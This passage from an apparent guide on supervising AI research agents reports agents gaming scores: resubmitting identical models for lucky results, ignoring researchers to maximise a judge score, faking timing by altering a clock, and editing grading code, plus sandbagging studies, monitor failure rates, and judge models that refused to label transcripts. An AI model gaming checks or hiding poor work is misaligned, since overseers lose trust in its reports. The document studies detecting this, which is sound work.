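| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
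| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in audit results came in the lower half of the ranking. The lowest-ranked deception method had a slightly positive score, yet it left the model more deceptive than before. With only four methods per failure, the researchers can't tell whether the audit results level off or keep improving slowly. The winning methods may also produce behaviour close to the safest that such small models can learn in half an hour.

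In another run on sycophancy, agents could try only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. The best of these beat the best method found without this restriction on the benchmarks, but in the audits it was less safe than that method and barely better than the original model. A supervisor who saw only the benchmark scores would have picked the wrong method.

### The best of many tries

Random noise also misleads when an agent can submit as often as it likes and only its best score counts. Suppose it submits 200 models of exactly the same quality. The average of the 200 scores would be close to the truth, but the leaderboard shows the highest, which is the luckiest. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best score will on average be about 2.7 standard deviations too high:

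| Submissions of equal quality | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In points, if the noise is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 |

The final loss of the engineer's training script had a standard deviation of 0.008 between identical runs. If the agent ran the unchanged script 200 times and reported only the lowest loss, the script would seem to have improved by 0.022, more than twice the 0.01 difference she cares about.

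In a real search the methods do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 200 would then score about 11.7 points above the average method. On average, half of that lead would be real and half would come from picking the highest of many noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' best scores are too high for this reason. Their results on the unseen benchmark are more trustworthy, because the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model there without any further selection.

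Some agents tried to exploit the noise. After the runs, a monitor checked the records of all 1,601 methods, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the ones it flagged, confirming cheating in 39 (2.4% of the total). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by luck. One reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the researchers reported.

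The true rate could be higher, since the monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they intended. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or pick out favourable runs.

Repeating a measurement is good practice when the agent reports the average, and it misleads only when the agent reports just the best result. Whether an agent benefits from repeating measurements therefore depends on the scoring rules.

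### Arcadia Impact's automated research runs

Resubmission played a larger part in three projects that the alignment team at Arcadia Impact ran in 2026. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred pull requests, each with a hypothesis and a result. A program scored every pull request on data the agents couldn't see and posted the score on a leaderboard. The agents could read one another's work. They could also learn from the scores which changes did well on the hidden data, so the data became a less independent test of their work with every submission.

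In the first project, the agents had to teach a model bundles of related concepts, such as the colour red, a dog and a triangle, so that it could fill in the rest when it saw only some of them. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. A closer look showed that the researcher had missed what three of the agents were doing. One had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public measure as uninformative and worked directly on the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden measure was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row. The team found that this hadn't reduced the overall quality of the run.

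The agents in the second project succeeded after their score could no longer measure improvement. They had to plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular trigger) in a model so that it would survive later training. Their first attempts already reached the maximum score. The agents then devised harder tests and used them to find a method whose backdoor survived random further training. Much the same happened when the team repeated the run with one agent fewer.

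Arcadia's researchers consider this by far their most successful run. They think the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise the score. That is plausible, but the three tasks differed in many other ways, and a clear technical goal may have helped as much as the useless score did. The run also became hard to follow because the agents described their work in increasingly private shorthand, and the researchers still had to work out whether the work was sound. Chen and colleagues' rule that agents must explain a method before testing it would help with this.

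The third project had the weakest measure. The agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community, and judge models scored the text. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out how the judges scored, noticed that the scores were noisy, and resubmitted the same text until it scored higher. The researchers asked for better research, but the agents put their original instruction to maximise the score first. The same thing happened in a second run with another Claude model. Arcadia's team concedes that fixing the conclusion in advance may have suggested to the agents that misleading work was acceptable.

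In another, smaller project, a developer told Claude Fable that only its result on a separate, hidden test set would count. Even so, the agent's last 13 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Telling an agent the real goal may not stop it from trying to raise the score it can see.

Arcadia's team found much of this behaviour by questioning the agents. At various points in a run, the researchers copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy about its work, while the original carried on undisturbed. A judge model then rated the agent from 0, for pursuing only the measure, to 100, for pursuing what the researcher wanted. The agents' answers were often frank. The ratings also helped identify useful work in a run that the researcher had written off. One agent had restarted without its earlier conversation and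 begun to gather data from an online forum, but it went back to chasing the score as soon as it lost first place.

The answers are weak evidence on their own. An agent can lie, and a question like "Would you behave differently without competition?" hints at the answer the researcher wants. The pull requests are better evidence because they record what the agent did. A supervisor can use low ratings to choose which pull requests to read first, but a high rating doesn't justify skipping one.

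### When the score also trains the agent

In these projects, agents used scores to choose between methods, but the scores didn't change the agents themselves. Developers can also use scores to train an agent through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make it more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score, or reward. When an agent exploits a fault in the score during an ordinary project, the supervisor can throw the result away. But if training rewards the same exploit, the agent may learn to use it in later work too.

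A developer can give one reward for the outcome or smaller rewards along the way. With only an outcome reward, an agent that takes 200 steps and fails gets no indication of which step was wrong, so it learns slowly. Rewards for each step give it more to learn from, but it may collect them without finishing the job. In one experiment, a simulated cyclist received a reward for moving towards its destination and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

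Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The developer assigns every state of the task a number, called its potential, that estimates how far along the agent is. If a step takes the agent from state s to state s′, it receives this extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is the potential, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains extra reward when it makes progress and loses the same amount if it undoes that progress. The potential must be zero in every final state, so the agent loses the extra reward it has collected when it finishes.

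Suppose an agent is repairing code in which two tests pass at the start. The potential is the number of passing tests, and γ is 1. The table compares this scheme with a simple bonus of 1 for each test the agent repairs:

| Agent's action | Tests passing afterwards | Simple bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a test | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| Break it again | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Repair it again | 3 | +1 | +1 |
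| Submit | Job over, potential set to 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | | +2 | −2 |

An agent that repairs the test once and submits gets a total of +1 from the simple bonus, less than the agent that breaks the test and repairs it again. Doing so repeatedly would earn even more. With the potential-based reward, both agents get a total of −2. In general, the intermediate potentials cancel out and leave −Φ(start), which the agent can't influence. Potential-based rewards can therefore speed up learning without changing which behaviour earns the most overall. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other form of extra reward that depends only on the states and actions will change the best behaviour in at least some tasks.

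However, the theorem only guarantees that whatever behaviour was best under the original reward stays best. If the outcome reward comes from a test suite that accepts wrong code, exploiting that suite remains the best behaviour. Stopping a colleague's job to get a clean timing also remains attractive unless the reward penalises it. The theorem concerns the best possible behaviour, and an agent with limited training may learn something else. It also doesn't cover a judge model that awards points for each step that looks good, because those points needn't cancel out when the agent returns to an earlier state.

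Rewards can also make a model's reasoning text less reliable as evidence for supervisors. If the program that assigns rewards reads this text and penalises any plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. OpenAI gives this as its reason for not penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. It wants to preserve monitorability, which it defines as how well a monitor can predict things about an agent's behaviour, such as deception.

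OpenAI didn't always keep to this policy. Its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* (CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning text) disclosed in May 2026 that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of released models. OpenAI said it had corrected the fault and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with the analysis after discussing it with OpenAI staff. The finding covers only limited, accidental grading, so it doesn't show that a developer could safely reward good-looking reasoning on purpose.

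The same caution applies to Arcadia's questions. If a developer rewarded agents for reassuring answers, the agents could learn to give such answers no matter what they were doing.

### Working rules for the engineer

Before the twenty experiments start, the engineer should set aside a final test set that neither she nor the agent will use until they have chosen a winner. The agent can use its scores on a separate validation set to improve its work. If the winner does poorly on the final test and she switches to the runner-up, she has used the final test to make a choice, so she needs fresh data to judge the runner-up. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues similarly used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods and kept the Petri audits for testing the one they chose.

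She should also limit the number of submissions. If all submissions are equally good, noise inflates the best of ten scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and the best of 200 by about 2.7. An agent can still use a limited number of tries to look for a lucky score, so the harness should choose the random seeds, run each submission several times, and put only the average on the leaderboard. If there is enough computing power for 200 runs and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 3 points, running 200 submissions once each would inflate the best score by about 8.2 points. Running 22 submissions nine times each reduces the noise in each average to 1 point and the inflation to about 1.9 points. But the agent can then try far fewer ideas, so she might instead run every idea once and repeat only the promising ones, with new seeds and without counting the first result.

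Repeated runs matter just as much when she compares ways of organising the agents. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their setup one at a time, and their agents seemed to do better without internet access, closing 29.4% of the gap compared with 23.3% in the full setup. But they had run each version only once, and they warn that repeats of the same version differed by more than these two results did.

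Finally, she needs a second measure that the agent isn't scored on. For the training script, she could have people rate a sample of the trained model's answers to customers' questions. If the loss keeps falling but the ratings don't improve, she should stop the search and look at what the agent has been changing. The agent shouldn't see the ratings, because it could start working towards them too. She should also tell it in her first instructions to report a score that has reached its maximum or seems to be mostly noise, since Arcadia's agents mostly ignored such guidance when it came halfway through a run.

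## Judge findings that no test can score

After the twenty experiments, the agent writes up its findings. The engineer can rerun the code and repeat the measurements, but the conclusion the agent draws from them can be wrong even if every number is right.

### Correct code, wrong conclusion

Suppose the agent reports that the model learns better when the script presents easy training examples before hard ones. It ran the old script, which uses a random order, and the new one six times each. The average loss was 1.500 with the old script and 1.470 with the new one. With the usual standard deviation of 0.008 between runs, the gap of 0.030 is more than six standard errors, so luck can't plausibly explain it. All the code tests pass, and the improvement also appears on the final test set.

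But while developing the new script, the agent had tried several learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. A higher rate worked best, so the agent kept it. The old script still ran at its original rate. When the engineer runs the random order at the higher rate, the average loss is 1.469. The learning rate explains the whole improvement, and the order of the examples made no difference.

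She can still use the better model. If she had believed the write-up, though, she might have told other teams to sort their training data for no benefit. A program could now check that both scripts get the same tuning, but only because somebody noticed that the tuning mattered.

| Part of the research | What a program can check | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Whether the experiments fit the budget | Whether the answer would be useful to anyone |
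| Design | Whether both scripts ran equally often on the same data | Whether some other difference could explain the result |
| Interpretation | Whether the numbers in the write-up match the logs | Whether they support the stated cause, and for which other models |
| Decision to publish | Whether the paper keeps to the page limit | Whether the finding is new and important enough |

### Two research questions, six days each

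In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on all four parts except the choice of question. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

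The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary conference review is less dependable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones.

One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build a detector that, without access to the right answers, warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. It could also get reviews from a separate AI that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

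The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the detector paper 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty rented machines. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

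The reasoning was much weaker. The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Kirgis and colleagues found five kinds of failure in the logs:

| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is publishable | Dropped promising hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data |
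| Uncreative response to criticism | Added caveats and narrowed their claims when reviewers objected to the design |
| No fresh start after a dead end | The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction in the days that remained |
| Poor sense of time and money | Left more than half of the model budget unspent; the personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five |
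| Drift from instructions | Exceeded the page limit, which alone would have ruled both papers out |

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But it listed serious objections alongside many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. One outside tool was more lenient, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or would have rejected any paper.

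Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better story, so dishonesty doesn't explain the result. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to see whether the model or the harness had caused the earlier problems. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings, whereas the other agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. Kirgis and colleagues judged that its experiments were again too small and that it contributed nothing new. They report no review of the agent's paper by the original authors.

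### What two cases can show

Two failures can't establish how often agents fail, especially since the two questions weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, agents that succeed on half of such questions would fail both a quarter of the time. Two failures would be less than 5% likely only if the success rate were above about 78%.

The logs are more informative, because they show how a run can fail even when the engineering is sound. But the reviewers may have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They acknowledge this and have published the reviews so that others can judge.

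The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have encouraged the detector agent to present its failed attempts as a finding. Newer models may do better than Claude Opus 4.8, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in BOBA-Bench.

### When approval stops being evidence

The human reviewers in the shadow evaluations had no trouble recognising bad work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is about research that looks good enough to pass. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a picture, although nobody can define exactly what one looks like. On hard-to-supervise tasks, people's judgement is systematically wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, believed without evidence that light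 travelled through an invisible medium called the aether.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a person's approval doesn't indicate that work is correct when no test can score it. The problem gets worse if developers train agents to win approval, because the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers miss.

In an invented example, an agent produces 100 findings, of which 70 are correct and 30 wrong. A reviewer approves all the correct ones, catches 24 of the wrong ones and misses six. Training then penalises the agent for the 24 errors. It learns to avoid half of them, and learns to make the other half look right:

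| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct findings | 70 | 82 |
| Wrong findings that the reviewer catches | 24 | 0 |
| Wrong findings that the reviewer misses | 6 | 18 |
| Approved findings | 76 | 100 |
| Wrong share of approved findings | 8% | 18% |

The agent has improved, yet its approved findings are less reliable than before. If it had really corrected all 24 errors, only 6% of the approved findings would be wrong. If it hides even two of the 24, approval is slightly less reliable than it was. The argument therefore depends on how many errors training hides and how many it removes. Bowkis and colleagues estimate neither number and report no experiment.

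They add that agents may make mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that researchers are checking whether it secretly pursues its own goals. Later experiments disproved the aether in physics, but people might discover an error in alignment research only after they have deployed a dangerous system.

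### Two ways to train better judgement

If direct human feedback is unreliable, developers could train agents on related tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, so that it learns to design new experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict bad measurements. The developer also can't confirm that the skill has carried over without a way to judge the new experiments, which was the original problem.

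The shadow evaluations offer a rough test of this idea. The agents were good at coding, which developers can train with automatic checks, but that skill didn't extend to deciding when a hypothesis deserved a better experiment. This is weak evidence, since nobody had trained the agents specifically to transfer the skill. Bowkis and colleagues recommend two better tests, one using research problems that experts can judge but beginners can't, and the other using problems that researchers solved after the model's training data ended.

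The other approach is to break a hard judgement into parts that are easier for people to check. In one version, called debate, two agents argue about a claim until they reach the point their disagreement depends on, and a person judges only that point.

This would have helped the engineer with the claim about easy examples. Tests can show whether the scripts worked as intended, and arithmetic can show whether the difference exceeds the noise. A program can list every setting that differs between the scripts, but somebody must decide which differences matter. She would probably have noticed the problem if she had seen the learning rates side by side. She would find it harder to judge whether the result holds for larger models, and splitting that question further might not help.

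Combining the parts into an overall conclusion is also hard. Imagine ten studies that all find a model safe, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that hides the fault, the chance is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that current methods, including debate, don't handle such shared errors well. Reviewers could be right to approve each careful study and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

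### Link each claim to its evidence

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes claim-level auditability, a way of breaking up research reports. An agent has to connect every important claim to the sources and reasoning steps behind it, and mark whether each source supports or contradicts the claim. A reader can then check one claim without reconstructing the whole run.

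An evaluation of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, shows why a report's claims should link to the evidence for them. The agent had to reduce the computation needed for training while keeping accuracy. Accuracy rose, but training took 23% more calculations and 18% more time. The agent's report still claimed that training was more efficient. The evaluators needed hours with the code and logs to work out what had happened. A direct link from the efficiency claim to the measurements of computation and time would have exposed the contradiction.

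The engineer could apply the method to the claim "Giving the model easy examples first lowered its loss by 0.030." Suppose the agent cites three pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss logs of the twelve runs | The new script reached a lower loss | No, because they don't identify the cause |
| Settings files of both scripts | The learning rates also differed | No, they suggest another explanation |
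| An earlier paper | The order helped a different model | No, it makes the claim more plausible but has no data on this model |

Rasheed and colleagues define four measures for such an audit. Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace to sources, here 1/1. Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim, here 0/3. Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions. It would be 0/1 if the agent had also found but left out a paper in which the order made no difference. Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim.

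A report can therefore cite a source for everything and still be unsupported. The engineer could correct the claim to "With easy examples first and a higher learning rate, the loss was 0.030 lower." Only the logs and settings files together establish this. The formula for soundness scores each source separately, so it could still give the corrected claim a zero. It would work better if it scored a claim's combined sources as a group.

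The measure of contradictions covers only the sources an agent has retrieved, so an agent that never looks for opposing evidence can get a perfect score. A person or a judge model also has to decide whether each source supports the claim. Rasheed and colleagues answer the objection that all this is slow by arguing that a short delay is better than a long investigation later. That is plausible, but they report no trial of the method, and the perfect scores in their example are illustrative.

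### How one laboratory checks its agents

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how scientists deal with these problems. Passi and Singh observed a team in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks using methods that scientists would accept. The team sets repeatable tasks, lets the agents finish without watching them continuously, and then examines the results and logs.

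In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's rule is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly, which happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and passed. The team found the shortcut only when it audited the agent's procedure. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

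Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 3, so an agent that uses only the middle fly gets the right answer, but it would have reported 5 if it had picked the last fly. Either way, a reader wouldn't learn how much the flies differ. Now that the team knows about the shortcut, it could add a dataset in which the fly with the most data is unusual, and an automatic test would catch the same mistake next time.

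Audits like this take time because the records are long. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

Ryo used a quicker check when the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging in the air. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. Passi and Singh present this as an example of monitoring, in which a scientist looks for a few telling signs instead of trying to follow every action.

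But a plot can look right when the labels are wrong. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the legs still alternate on the plot. A short artificial recording in which the leg lifts at a known frame would expose the shift.

The team also disagreed about how much detail to put in an agent's prompt. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that the maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the team would be testing its own instructions. Ryo expected the minimal prompt to cost more because the agent would have to explore. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly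 better with the maximal prompt, but that prompt cost more to run.

The fieldwork covers one team whose job was to test agents, so it can't show how often such errors occur or how scientists supervise agents in everyday research. But it shows that the scientists needed to know how the work should be done to recognise a bad result. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, which would make links like those Rasheed and colleagues propose easier to use.

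The engineer can give the agent detailed instructions, such as to tune every script equally and change one thing at a time, because she isn't testing its independence. These instructions would have prevented the mistake about easy examples, but she can give them only for problems she foresees. Before she accepts the next conclusion, she should ask the agent to list everything that differed between the runs, then check the list against the settings files.

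## Read the logs with AI help, and check the reader

The engineer can read two settings files herself, but not the full transcripts of twenty experiments. A company that runs thousands of agents produces far more text than its staff can read. Supervisors therefore leave much of the reading to judge models. A judge can overlook misconduct or report misconduct that never happened, so its labels need testing, just as a test suite does.

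### From a question to a flag that someone can check

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this work. The researchers come from the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, METR and several other research organisations.

The procedure starts with people choosing a question and reading some transcripts. Suppose the engineer wants to know how often her agents explain away a failing test, as many did in FeatureArc. She reads a varied sample, including runs that passed, failed, hit an error or finished suspiciously fast. Then she writes a definition that a stranger could apply: "The agent states that a failing test is unrelated to its change, but has not run that test on the starting code." She adds examples of what counts and what doesn't, and decides how to classify borderline cases, such as an agent that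 makes the comparison only after making the claim.

A simple program can answer some questions at almost no cost, for example by listing every command that cancels a job. A judge model is useful when the same behaviour can take many forms. Dubois and colleagues describe agents that did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks. Some transcripts showed the agents refusing to carry out key steps. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few of these refusals, but the agents refused in too many ways for a word search to count them. The researchers therefore had a judge model sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

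Next, people label a sample of transcripts, ideally without seeing the judge's answers. The sample has to include runs that the judge didn't flag, or people won't find the bad runs it missed. If careful readers could disagree about the behaviour, several people should label each run. Comparing their labels with the judge's gives the detection rate, which is the share of bad runs that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless runs that it flags.

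In the refusal example, the judge chose the right category for 99% of 400 samples. Supervisors should expect lower accuracy for most misconduct, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise. The comparison also showed that the definition missed some agents that had given up and claimed the task was unsolvable, so the researchers added this behaviour to the category of indirect refusals. After a change like that, the judge needs to be tested on new examples, because the new definition was written to fit the old ones. It also needs retesting whenever the team switches to another judge model, since models can interpret the same instructions differently.

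Finally, the judge should cite the passage behind every flag. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes report things that a transcript plainly doesn't contain. Asking for line numbers reduces these false claims and lets a person check a flag without reading the whole run. Citations help less when the problem is something the agent failed to do. In the engineer's case, the judge can cite the agent's claim about the failing test, but no single line shows that the agent never ran the test on the starting code, so she would also need a program that lists all the test runs.

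### Transect and a run of 13 million tokens

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that links every label to its source. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, tried the tool on the detector agent's run from the shadow evaluations. They identify the agent's model as Claude Opus 4.7, but Kirgis and colleagues, who ran the evaluation, gave it as Claude Opus 4.8. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The main agent started helper agents 79 times, and these helpers produced 89% of the tokens.

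Transect arranges the run on a timeline of the main agent's 580 outputs. Ordinary programs extract the facts already in the record, such as when a helper started, when the human operator sent a message and how many tokens each activity used. A judge model then labels what the agent was doing at each output, using a list of activities that people defined beforehand. A reviewer can go from any label to the passage it describes.

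The timeline showed that little of the run went into new ideas. The judge labelled only two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis, compared with 56 as reflecting. About three quarters of the tokens went into writing and reviewing the paper, and about 0.2% into thinking up solutions. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues had found by other means. But the judge could give each output only one main label, so an idea that came up during other work may not have counted. Pilditch and colleagues caution that a missing label is weak evidence that the behaviour didn't occur.

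The judge, also Claude Opus 4.7, labelled every output five times, and all five labels agreed for 474 outputs (81.7%). Pilditch and colleagues stress that this measures consistency, not accuracy. A judge that always mistook planning for reflection would be perfectly consistent. Measuring accuracy would require labels from people who had read the same passages independently. The repeats are still useful, because the 106 outputs with conflicting labels are a sensible place for a person to start reading.

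Other labels had narrower meanings than a reader might assume. A helper agent's label describes the task the main agent gave it, which may differ from what the helper did. Transect found 922 cases in which one agent accessed a file that another had written, but couldn't determine the purpose of 558 of them.

In one of the most useful checks, Pilditch and colleagues searched public registries of research papers for the references in the agent's paper. They found no match for 18 of the 46, compared with 4 of 69 in the human researchers' paper on the same question. A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented a reference, but a reviewer can check those 18 first.

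### What judges catch and miss

To measure a judge's errors, a supervisor needs transcripts for which people already know the answer. METR (2025) published a collection of 10,919 transcripts called MALT, short for Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts. It covers reward hacking and sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability by deliberately doing worse than it could. These are the largest groups:

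| Transcripts | Number | How METR obtained them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 103 | Searched ordinary runs for odd scores and telltale words, then had people review them |
| Sandbagging and related behaviour | 1,505 | Told a model to behave this way |
| Harmless, checked | 1,014 | Had people review them |
| Presumed harmless | 8,229 | Found no sign of misconduct, but did not review them; METR expects about 6% to be mislabelled |

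The sandbagging transcripts are partly synthetic. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its tasks, and the model often mentioned the instruction in its reasoning. METR then had another model edit the text, so that "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". A model that chose to sandbag might never write down anything so obvious. METR found no severe case of sandbagging in its ordinary runs, so nobody knows how well these results apply to models that sandbag without being told to.

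METR's judges gave each transcript a score from 0 to 10. Flagging runs at a lower score catches more bad runs but raises more false alarms. METR compared the judges at a false-positive rate of 5%, which was about as much as its staff could handle during an evaluation. At that rate, the best judges caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. The reward-hacking figure comes from only 103 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 94%.

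In one of the surprising misses, an agent had to make a program faster but instead changed the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code described the trick. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without interfering with any timers.

Hiding the agent's reasoning text from the judge had little effect on how well it detected reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. But it made sandbagging harder to detect, because deliberately poor work can look like an honest failure. METR thinks some sandbagging can't be detected in a single transcript, and that supervisors may have to compare a model's results across many tasks.

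A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Hall appears to be the Andrew Hall whom Mother Jones describes as a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude. At the same false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every judge caught a case in which OpenAI's o3 had changed the grading function so that it would always pass and had explained the plan in its reasoning text. The judges missed some less obvious cases.

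Newer judges therefore seem to have improved on reward hacking but hardly at all on sandbagging. Even the improvement is uncertain, because METR had put part of MALT online in 2025 and the newer models may have seen it in training. Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the transcripts. Rewording the prompt would probably have solved this, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable. A supervisor who sets up an automatic check should make sure it doesn't count a refusal as a clean result.

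Hall and Thompson conclude that AI judges aren't yet suitable where a supervisor must catch nearly every bad run, but are very useful for estimating how common bad runs are. The second claim is weaker than the first, because when bad runs are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the estimate.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a company has 100,000 runs, of which 1% are bad, and a judge that flags 98% of bad runs and 5% of harmless ones. The judge flags 980 of the 1,000 bad runs and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 980 of the 5,930 flags, or about one in six, are correct.

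The judge hasn't become less accurate than it was in testing. There are simply 99 harmless runs for every bad one, so even a small error rate produces more false flags than true ones. With the same judge, the result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Share of runs that are bad | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 980 | 4,950 | 16.5% |
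| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 68.5% |

If a person needs ten minutes to check a flag, 5,930 flags take almost 1,000 hours, and some agents will have finished their work long before anyone checks their flags. If 1% of runs are bad, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 1% for half the flags to be correct. It could do this by raising the score needed to flag a run, but the judge would then miss more bad runs.

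A 5% false-positive rate is more manageable in a small evaluation. With 1,000 runs, METR's staff would have about 50 false alarms to read.

Companies with more runs can have a second judge review the flags before people see them. Anthropic does something similar with the transcripts its system flags each week. If the second judge had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 960 of the 980 true flags and about 248 of the 4,950 false ones. About four in five of the remaining flags would be true.

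But the same passages may mislead both judges. Suppose half the false flags come from runs that would look suspicious to any judge, such as a legitimate task that involves editing a test program. The second judge would confirm all of those and 5% of the rest, leaving about 2,600 false flags. Only 27% of the flags that reached a person would be true. Rerunning the same model is especially likely to repeat mistakes, since Transect's judge gave identical labels more than 80% of the time when rerun.

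### Estimating how common a behaviour is

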